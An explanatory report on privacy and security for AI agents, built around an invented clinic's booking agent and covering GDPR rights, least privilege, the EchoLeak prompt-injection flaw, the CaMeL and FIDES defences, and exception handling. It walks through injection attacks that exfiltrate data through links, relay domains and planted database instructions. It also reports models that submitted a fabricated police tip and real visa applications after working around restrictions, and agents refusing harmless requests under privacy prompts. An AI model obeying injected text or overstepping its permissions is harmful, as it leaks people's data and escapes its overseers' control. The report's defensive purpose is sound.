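People also have a right to see their data, to have it corrected and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. The EDPS expects these rights to be "very difficult" to put into practice with agents that remember and share information. Suppose a patient tells the clinic that it has the wrong telephone number. A receptionist corrects the record, but the old number may survive in the agent's memory, in a summary of an earlier session and on a supplier's server. The clinic can't honestly say it has corrected the number unless the designers have made it possible to search all of these places. Logs add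 another copy, and the clinic has to weigh the patient's rights over that copy against the need to investigate errors.

### Chains of suppliers

The ICO says an organisation remains responsible for the personal data its agent processes, however independently the agent works. When several companies are involved, it is harder to say what each is responsible for. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, argues that the law already imposes plenty of duties but assigns them to roles and sectors that don't match how an agent's work passes between companies. A supervisor may see only the final output, even though the important event happened inside another company's tool and that company may hold the logs.

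The AEPD says the controller should map where the data goes and record the legal role of everyone who receives it. The clinic would list the software firm, the laboratory whose model the firm uses, and any outside service the agent calls. It would also have to check whether any of them uses the data for its own purposes, such as training models.

According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several global technology companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. The regulator told them that this would violate the GDPR, and says it has secured clear commitments that it won't happen. The commitments cover training, but they don't stop agents from reading the messages. The regulator also notes that people who write to somebody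 with a connected agent are unlikely to know that it exists. The clinic's patients probably wouldn't know either unless the clinic told them.

### Contextual integrity

Under the legal principles, whether a use of data is acceptable depends mainly on its purpose. In the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging it by its social setting. On her theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting where it takes place.

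Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing just one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. If a patient tells a doctor about their depression in confidence, it would be a violation for the doctor to tell the patient's employer. A new kind of flow that breaks an established norm is suspect, but it may be justified if it serves the aims of the setting, such as treating the sick, better than the old practice.

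Under data minimisation, the clinic's agent should not read a diagnosis to decide how long an appointment should be if the booking system already gives the length. Contextual integrity is less strict. Receptionists often ask why a patient wants to come in, so it seems to allow the agent to read the diagnosis if it merely takes over their job. This could even improve privacy, because the receptionist would no longer need to know. But whatever the agent reads goes into its prompt, and so probably to the company that runs the model, which few patients would expect.

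Suppose a patient's daughter replies from a shared family address to an appointment confirmation and asks what the appointment is for. The agent should not tell her the diagnosis unless the patient has agreed, as an elderly father might if his daughter manages his appointments. Contextual integrity requires this because the patient spoke to the doctor in confidence and the daughter is a new recipient. Purpose limitation doesn't clearly settle the question, since a helpful reply might be part of arranging the appointment. The agent can't infer the patient's agreement from a friendly email, so the clinic needs to record it where the agent's software can check it.

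Contextual integrity offers little guidance on whether a booking agent may remember a patient's diagnosis for next year. Patients expect medical records to last, but few have any expectations about whether booking software keeps its own notes. Contextual integrity is generally weak when applied to new technology, because norms have hardly formed. Storage limitation is more useful here. Next year's agent can look up whatever it needs in the current record, while the agent's own note from this year might describe an illness from which the patient has since recovered.

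### Do agents disclose data they don't need?

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents reveal private details that a task doesn't require. It used 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a site where programmers share code. In each task, the agent received an instruction and an invented chat, email thread or set of notes, which contained both the information it needed and private details it didn't. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code using a chat that also mentioned somebody's upcoming absence from work. It approved the code and disclosed the absence in its comment. None of the tasks involved an attacker. A language model, GPT-4o, checked every action for private details.

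The researchers then repeated the tasks with a privacy prompt that warned the agent that the material might contain information it shouldn't use, explained what counted as sensitive, and gave worked examples.

| Model behind the agent | Leaked private details | Leaked, with privacy prompt | Completed the task | Completed, with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
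| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The prompt reduced leaks for every model, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by about two to six percentage points. Most of this drop occurred because the agents refused harmless requests, such as requests to comment on a post.

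Most of the improvement, however, came from tasks that involved writing a forum post. At least one model leaked something in 89 of these 96 tasks before the change, and in 18 afterwards. In the other 150 tasks, the number with a leak fell only from 73 to 55. For comments on code, it rose from 10 to 11 out of 20.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's agents leak. They may also make the tested agents look safer than they are, because none completed even half the tasks, and an agent that gets stuck before it writes anything can't leak. The test also counted only what the agents typed into a website. Every agent had already received all the private details in its prompt, and under the GDPR that processing would need its own justification.

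*GapLeak* (2026) reports that when a web agent lacks information it seems to need, it tends to look in sources it isn't authorised to use. A website with manipulated instructions can then get the agent to disclose what it has collected. Telling agents to use only what the task required reduced these disclosures but didn't eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The clinic could face a similar problem if an insurer's web form required a reason for the visit. An agent told not to open the medical notes might do so anyway to complete the form if it still had a working tool for opening them.

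This is more precisely a limitation of instructions, although *GapLeak* presents it as a limitation of data minimisation and least privilege. An agent that can still open the notes isn't working under least privilege, regardless of the instructions in its prompt.

### Access for one task at a time

Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted objected that too little access would significantly limit what agents can do. Some preferred to give agents plenty of information from the start, because context helps an agent perform better and produce more personalised results.

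Others suggested that users choose what an agent may see for each purpose, and give it more access once it has proved reliable. The ICO compares this kind of control to least privilege. In the invented clinic, a request to move an appointment would give the agent the calendar and one patient's contact details. A request to send pre-operation instructions would add the name of the procedure, for that patient only, and the access would end with the task. Over a year the agent would handle a lot of medical information, but never all of it at once.

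This works if somebody can say in advance what data each task needs. The booking agent has perhaps a dozen kinds of task, so a programmer could write the list in a day. For more varied work, another model could select the data. *GapLeak* describes AirGapAgent, a system in which one model passes on only the user data that the current task requires. But when Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the material before their agents saw it, the results were unsatisfactory. A filtering model has to judge what is necessary, which is the same judgement the agents were getting wrong.

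The objection is strongest for personal assistants, which may need messages, calendars, accounts and a record of past behaviour, much of it about other people. Asking permission each time would stop helping once the user began to approve every request without reading it. The ICO admits it is unclear what technical measures could let agents reach their goals while handling data appropriately.

The GDPR measures necessity against a purpose, so it isn't enough for data to be useful. A company can make more data "necessary" by promising a more ambitious service, which is why the ICO's warning about overly broad purposes matters. The clinic has less room to do this because its patients want an appointment, and almost everything in their records is irrelevant to booking one.

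## Limiting what an agent can read, send and change

To give its agent access for one task at a time, the invented clinic has to set new permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations rarely do this for employees, and settled for permissions by job role, because nobody could reissue each person's access that often. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions each time.

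### Least privilege in practice

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a deployer can limit an agent. For the task of moving one appointment, the clinic could set them like this:

| Level | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tools | The model receives descriptions of only the calendar, contact and message tools |
| Calls | The message tool works only after the booking has changed |
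| Arguments | The change must concern this patient's booking |
| Returned data | The contact tool returns an address and omits the rest of the record |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that looks for free appointments can't send messages |

Reading and writing should be separate permissions. The sub-agent that looks for free appointments needs to read the calendar but not change it. If its calendar tool is read-only, no injected instruction can make it cancel anything.

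The scaffold also needs credentials, the digital keys to the calendar and the record system. A thief who stole a permanent key to every record could use it for years. The scaffold could instead obtain a key that opens only one patient's contact details and expires after ten minutes. The record system would then reject any other request, even if a bug in the scaffold let one through. The key should stay out of the prompt, since the model can request a tool call without it.

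Isolated execution matters most for agents that run commands on a computer. It confines those commands to a sandbox with its own files and restricted network access. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an injected command that tries to read a programmer's secret keys and send them to a stranger's server. A file sandbox stops the command from reading the keys, which are outside the project folder, and a network sandbox stops it from sending data to an unapproved server. Such protection is often optional. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but only if the user turns this on, according to the security company Sophos. OpenClaw's own documentation describes the container as "not a perfect security boundary".

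A list of permitted destinations limits where data can go. The clinic's list might contain the laboratory's server and the addresses on patients' files. The list has to cover every way data can leave, including images that a mail program loads automatically.

Working out what access a task needs is harder than enforcing the limits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that an agent may discover new subgoals during a task, and that an advance estimate of the access it needs can be too narrow or too broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that an agent should get more access only through explicit authorisation. Computing permissions from text is also risky, because someone can manipulate a request to ask for more access than the task requires. The clinic can avoid this by writing the permissions for each kind of task in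 advance, so that an email determines only which kind applies.

Telling an agent to prefer a weaker tool isn't enough if it also has a powerful one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites the ToolPrivBench test, in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure. If the clinic's calendar tool timed out, an agent that also had an administrator's tool might well use that instead. Yet fine-grained permissions remain uncommon, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which mentions the agent IronClaw, whose sandboxed tools have just four permissions.

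### Private data, outside text and a way out

Prompt injection leads to a leak when an agent can access private data, read text that an attacker can write, and send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that anyone who runs an agent with all three abilities is at risk, because models can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

The leak needs every one of these conditions. The attacker's text has to reach the model, the model has to have access to something worth stealing, and the stolen data has to get out. The clinic could break this chain in three ways:

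- An agent that answers emails about opening hours has no patient data to leak, so it can safely read mail from anyone and reply.
- An agent that sends reminders from the calendar every night doesn't read mail, so a hostile email never reaches it. This assumes that the calendar contains no text written by outsiders.
- An agent that sorts mail and looks up records, but can't send anything, could still follow a hostile instruction. The records would stay inside the clinic.

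Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any one session, or work under supervision. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. This matters because an injected instruction could make an agent cancel all of Friday's appointments even if the agent can't send data.

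The booking agent seems to need all three properties, because it reads outside mail, looks up patients and sends confirmations. But Meta counts an agent that can send only to trusted recipients as lacking the third property, so the clinic could keep sending confirmations if they went only to the address on the patient's file. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

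Meta says the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, such as confusing the two patients called Maria Santos.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that combined all three conditions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in *EchoLeak*, using the account published by Aim Labs, which found the flaw. Copilot could read any emails and files its user could read, and also retrieved emails from outside the organisation. An attacker only had to send the user an email with hidden instructions.

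When the user later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions made the model put sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its answer. The user's program then automatically contacted that address, sending the details to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

Microsoft had three defences. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A list of permitted domains stopped the user's program from loading content from unknown servers, but one permitted domain belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from anywhere on request, so the attacker could use it as a relay.

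The underlying design problem was that outside email and internal documents went into the same prompt, and the answer could trigger an outgoing request without anyone's approval. Reddy and Gujral recommend a hard separation between trusted and untrusted content. One method they suggest is to put tags around outside text and instruct the model not to obey anything inside them. This separation is still soft, because it works only if the model follows the instruction.

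Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

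The details of the fix come second-hand from Reddy and Gujral, who report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. This restriction removes one of the three conditions, but it also makes Copilot ignore some relevant mail. They also report that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which is another filter.

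*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A hostile email led Copilot to hide data in a link, which the user had to click for the attack to work. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the particular route by which data leaves. This stops the known attack, but the private data and the outside text are still in the same prompt, so someone who finds another route could take the data that way.

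### CaMeL: plan first, read later

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system meant to remove the cause of prompt injection. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model decides what to do without reading any outside text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

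*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together. Suppose a receptionist at the invented clinic types "Summarise this morning's email from the laboratory and send the summary to Dr Okafor."

1. The planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the email, summarise it, send the summary to Dr Okafor.
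2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable, without passing it to the planning model.
3. The quarantined model receives the text and returns a summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps tags on every value that record where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the tags of the email.
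5. Before the interpreter sends the message, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

The guarantee is called control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the laboratory's email contained an instruction to forward patient records, the agent would not forward them, because the program has no step for doing so. Data from the email may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch.

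This guarantee doesn't cover the contents of the variables, so a hostile email can still produce a false summary. If the receptionist had asked the agent to send the summary to "the doctor named in the email", the email could also have chosen the recipient. The tags and policies are meant to catch this. For example, a policy might forbid taking a recipient's address from an untrusted source.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

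CaMeL's planning model must write the whole program before the system reads any data. FIDES, a Microsoft system, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

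When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people on both lists may read it:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The labels change what happens in the loop.

1. A tool returns data with a label on each field. An email's date might be trusted while its text is untrusted.
2. If a field is less trusted or more confidential than the prompt so far, the scaffold stores it in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the prompt.
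3. The model can use the name in a tool call, and the scaffold fills in the contents. In this way the model can forward a text it has never received.
4. If the next step depends on the contents, the model can put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to, say, yes or no. A one-word answer leaves an attacker very little room for instructions.
5. The model can also open the variable. The text then enters the prompt, and everything the model produces afterwards carries the text's label.
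6. Before each tool call, the scaffold checks the policy.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the request and its arguments are trusted, which stops outsiders from directing the agent. The second allows data to be sent only if everyone who will receive it is on the data's list of permitted readers, which limits the damage even when outsiders do direct the agent. A deployer can loosen these policies for particular tools, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

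The formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. It requires that if the agent carries out the same sequence of steps on two versions of the clinic's data that differ only in their confidential parts, everything an outsider can observe must be the same. So the agent can't copy confidential data to a place where outsiders can read it.

### A hostile email at the clinic

Suppose the fictional clinic has an agent built like FIDES. A stranger posing as an auditor writes to the mailbox and asks for patient records to be forwarded to an outside address.

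| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's instruction to deal with new mail | Trusted | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | The stranger, clinic staff |
| Maria Santos's record | Trusted | Maria Santos, clinic staff |
| Anything that combines the email and the record | Untrusted | Clinic staff |

The last row follows from the rules for combining labels. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and the clinic's staff are the only people on both lists.

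1. The run starts from the clinic's instruction, so the prompt is trusted.
2. The scaffold fetches the email, stores its text in a variable and gives the model the variable's name.
3. The model has the quarantined model classify the email as "move", "cancel", "confirm" or "other". The answer is "other", and the agent leaves the email for a receptionist.

The attack would normally end there. But the model is able to open the variable, and suppose that it does.

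4. The stranger's text enters the prompt, which becomes untrusted. The model follows the instruction and requests Maria Santos's record. The clinic's policy treats reading as harmless in itself, so the scaffold supplies the record.
5. The model requests a message to the outside address with the record attached.
6. The scaffold checks the call. The request came from an untrusted prompt, so it fails the first policy. The stranger is not among the permitted readers, so it fails the second policy too. Either failure would be enough. The scaffold refuses the call and returns the refusal to the model.

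The prompt stays untrusted after this, so the scaffold would also block the next patient's legitimate confirmation. The clinic should start a new run for each email.

Genuine emails are harder to handle because the agent has to act on an outsider's text. If a policy stopped Maria Santos's email from having any influence, the agent couldn't move her appointment. The four-way classification is a compromise that lets the agent use the email to select one of a few actions. The clinic also has to accept a new date from the email, and it should check that the booking belongs to the patient whose address the email came from. Someone who broke into her email account could still cancel her appointment, but they could also do that by writing to a human receptionist.

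### How much work agents can still do

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables preserve as much of the agent's usefulness as possible.

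| Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, the ordinary agent completes about 82% of tasks without security checks and 41% with them, while FIDES completes 52%. Even with FIDES, that is a large drop. The policies caused some failures by design, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Other failures were mistakes by GPT-4o, such as confusing variable names. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

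Newer models also lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 multi-step professional tasks, in which a main agent delegated work to four others. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These figures don't include the further loss from data policies, because the researchers ran CaMeL without any. They also had to add a description of each tool's output, since a planning model can't write a program to process data whose format it doesn't know.

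Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are a much worse fit. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model had to write out in advance what to do about every window or pop-up that might appear. The average plan grew to 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The best versions kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Policies are also hard to write for such agents, because a click at the same point on the screen may log in or delete a file, depending on what is there. The clinic would do better to give its agent a proper booking tool than to have it click through the old booking program.

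Recent models also resist many attacks on their own. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no structural protection, compared with 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 36.1% against GPT-4.1. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and the researchers warn that people who adapt their attacks to the target have had some success against every leading model tested.

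### Agents that pass work to other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They built a system with a main agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

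The database agent and the main agent both correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The main agent then inserted the summary, which contained that text, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent took the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model treated the planted text as trusted and added an email to the outsider.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The main agent may ask a second agent to "send the provided content to the recipient", while passing the content in variables that the second agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra separation lowered the task completion rate by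 about three percentage points in the 112-task test.

Protecting each agent separately already stops most of the benchmark's attacks, as the 0.2% shows. But a single deliberate attack through the gap can still succeed, so a clinic whose agent delegates to sub-agents would have to find out how the agent and its sub-agents pass text to each other.

### Somebody has to write the policies

Both systems depend on correct labels, and the tests of FIDES made labelling unusually easy. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a deployer doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. The invented clinic might label its calendar as trusted because only staff can edit it directly, and forget that an online form copies each patient's "reason for visit" into the calendar entry. An attacker could then put an instruction in the form, and the scaffold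 would treat it as trusted.

Confidentiality labels can be wrong as well. FIDES labelled an email as readable only by its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. At the clinic, the list of permitted readers for a record would have to include any relative the patient has authorised.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a second model derives the policies from the user's request. This saves work, but the guarantee then covers only the policy the model wrote, which may not match the user's request.

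Some rules are also awkward to express as a check on one tool call. "Every cancelled appointment must lead to a new booking or a note to a receptionist" requires an action after the cancellation, so there is no single call to refuse. Nikolaou and colleagues handle such rules by examining CaMeL's program before it runs. Their software maps all the paths the program could take and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the software sometimes rejects a safe program.

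### Leaks through permitted channels

A list of permitted destinations does not protect data if an attacker can get the data out through one of them. In EchoLeak, the data left through an approved Microsoft domain. The clinic could make the same mistake by approving a file-sharing service because the laboratory uses it, even though anybody can open an account there.

Explicit secrecy doesn't stop people from inferring confidential data from which tool calls an agent makes and in what order. The clinic's bookings in the dialysis room, for example, would still reveal a diagnosis. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would prevent this, but rejected it as too restrictive because it would practically forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything confidential.

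Attackers can exploit permitted choices too. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website without leaving its plan. At the clinic, a cleverly worded email could get the quarantined model to answer "cancel" when the patient wanted to confirm. No data would leak, but the patient would lose the appointment.

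### Users who approve without reading

When a policy refuses a legitimate call, a person can approve it. Meta requires at least this much supervision when an agent needs all three properties, but cautions that users may confirm warnings blindly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares the problem to permissions on mobile phones, where people tire of requests and grant more than they should.

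Suppose a receptionist at the invented clinic has to approve 60 messages a day, and one in a thousand is wrong. A wrong one would appear about every 17 working days, and by then few people would still be reading carefully. If the scaffold sent routine confirmations to addresses on file without approval, and requested approval only for the two or three messages a day that break a policy, each request would be unusual enough to be worth reading. The scaffold could also show the reason for the request, such as "this message contains part of a medical record and the recipient is not on the patient's file", so that the receptionist doesn't have to search the message for the problem.

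This makes false refusals a safety problem as well as a nuisance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring them and the burden on users, in addition to the share of attacks a system prevents. A clinic can measure false refusals fairly easily by counting how often receptionists override a refusal. If they approve nearly everything, either the policy is too strict or they have stopped reading, and someone should check a sample of the approved messages to find out which.

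## What an agent should do when something unexpected happens

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do harm if it responds badly to something unexpected. The invented clinic lets its agent read the calendar and write to patients at the addresses on file. If the calendar is wrong, the agent may send patients false information without breaking any rule about who may receive what.

### Faults, errors and exceptions

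Engineers who work on dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or breakdown, such as a damaged disk or a mistake in a program. It can produce an error, an incorrect state inside the system, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure occurs when the error stops the system from doing what its users rely on it to do. A fault can exist for years without producing an error, and a well-designed system can correct an error before it causes a failure.

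An exception is a condition that stops a task from going on as planned. If programmers foresee it, they can write a handler, which is code that runs when the condition occurs. For example, the clinic's software firm can foresee that two patients will sometimes want the same slot, and have the scaffold offer the second patient the next free one. An unforeseen exception has no handler, and it may be a common event that the designers didn't think of.

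When an operation fails in an ordinary program, the program typically looks for a matching handler in the function where it failed, then in each calling function in turn. If it finds none, it stops with an error message. An agent's scaffold usually passes the error message to the model instead, as the result of the tool call, and the model makes another request. Because a model will respond to almost anything, an agent rarely stops just because nobody planned for the situation.

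An agent's ability to adapt to unexpected events is often useful. If a calendar supplier changes its date format, a simple booking script may crash and stay broken until a programmer repairs it. An agent can probably read the new format and carry on, but it may also carry on when a crash would have been better.

### Forty cancellations

Suppose the invented clinic runs its agent every evening to check the next day's bookings and tell patients about any changes.

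1. At 17:50 the company that hosts the calendar restarts it after an update. Because of a wrong setting, the calendar connects to an empty test database.
2. At 18:00 the agent requests tomorrow's bookings. The calendar returns an empty list in the correct format with no error message, so the scaffold treats it as a normal result.
3. The scaffold has kept that morning's list, which contains 40 bookings for tomorrow. The model compares the two lists and concludes that all 40 bookings are void.
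4. The clinic has instructed the agent to tell patients promptly about cancellations. The model requests 40 messages. Each is addressed to the right patient and contains nothing confidential, so the scaffold sends them all.
5. At 18:20 the hosting company corrects the setting, and the bookings reappear. By then some patients have arranged to go to work, and others are looking for another doctor.

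The wrong setting was the fault, the empty list and the model's conclusion were errors, and the 40 false cancellations were the failure. No part of the system reported an exception. If the calendar had been unreachable, the scaffold would have received an error message, and the model would have had an obvious reason to wait.

An ordinary program could have sent the same messages if a programmer had written a rule to cancel any appointment that disappears from the calendar. But that rule would have been in the code for months, and a colleague might have asked what would happen if the whole list disappeared. Nobody could have reviewed the agent's rule in advance, because it didn't exist until six o'clock that evening.

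### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, an agent took a harmful action that its instructions had not ruled out. Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which had a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

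Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed on 9 October a false homicide tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police, which the company had found in late September. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the model was apparently just producing example content, and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

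The instructions had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open an account, buy anything, give out personal data or make a destructive submission, but they hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of forbidden actions, where an omission lets something harmful through. Arguably the list did cover the case, since a false homicide tip can waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person. But then the rule worked only if the model recognised that the tip was destructive.

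The report also covers forms that a different model should not have submitted. According to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026), the model was assigned to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted incomplete visa applications. It submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and officials had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them.

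A rule to stop when something goes wrong would have prevented the visa applications, if the model had followed it. The missing practice page would have triggered the rule, so its author wouldn't have needed to anticipate visa applications. The rule would not have prevented the police tip. The page loaded and the form worked, so from the model's side nothing had gone wrong. To prevent the tip, the designers would have needed to make the model refuse by default any action that no rule permits.

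Such a default can rule out useful work. Much of what people do on the web, including searching, involves submitting a form, so an agent that could never submit one would be nearly useless there. A scaffold could permit submissions to the practice server and a few named search engines, and refuse the rest. Anthropic chose a broader limit and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing, although this is weaker evidence that they would block cases nobody has found yet.

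Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report, including models getting around technical restrictions to reach data, "persistence", in which the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company says these cases had minimal real-world effects. Cross points out that persistence also makes agents useful, so a developer can't simply train it away.

### From detection to a response

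The clinic's scaffold first has to detect that something is wrong. The empty calendar didn't produce an error message, so the scaffold can't rely on those, but it can check whether results are plausible. The software firm could have it hold all messages if the number of bookings falls by more than half in a day, or if the agent tries to write to more than ten patients at once. Neither check requires anyone to predict the cause, so both also work for faults that nobody foresaw.

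Next, the scaffold has to classify the exception, because the response depends on whether the problem is likely to pass, which actions the agent has already completed, and how much harm the next step could do.

| Response | When it is suitable | In the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The problem may be temporary, and repeating the call does no harm | Request the bookings again after five minutes |
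| Substitute | The designers have approved another source or tool | Read last night's backup of the calendar |
| Stop | Going on could do harm, and waiting does little | Send nothing and leave a note for the morning |
| Escalate | Someone has to decide before the morning | Ring the receptionist on call |

With this procedure, the agent would have requested the list again at 18:05 and then checked the backup. The backup would have shown 40 bookings, which contradicted the calendar, so the scaffold would already have been holding the messages by 18:20.

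An agent can safely retry reading a calendar, but retrying an email may send a duplicate. This happens if the mail system sends the message but the connection breaks before the agent receives confirmation. The scaffold can give each message a unique number so that the mail system discards repeats, and it should also limit the number of attempts.

The scaffold should allow only substitutes from a list that the designers have approved, so that a resourceful model can't choose its own. The visa model in effect replaced a practice page with the real one, which suited the task of completing a form but defeated the purpose of practising.

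If an exception fits none of the categories, the agent should stop. The designers can set this default without knowing what the exception will be. The evening check can easily stop before it sends its first message, because it hasn't changed anything yet. Stopping is harder halfway through changing a booking, when the patient may have lost one appointment and not yet received another.

### When to ask a person

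Asking a person takes time, and most of an agent's actions are probably fine. Let *p* be the chance that a planned action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. On average, it pays to ask when

p × L > c.

Say a wrong cancellation costs the clinic and the patient €30 in telephone calls and wasted time, the chance of error is 2%, and a receptionist's answer costs €1.50. For a single message, the expected loss is

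0.02 × €30 = €0.60,

which is less than €1.50, so the agent may send it without asking. For a batch of 40 it is

0.02 × 40 × €30 = €24,

so the agent should ask. With these numbers, asking becomes worthwhile at three messages.

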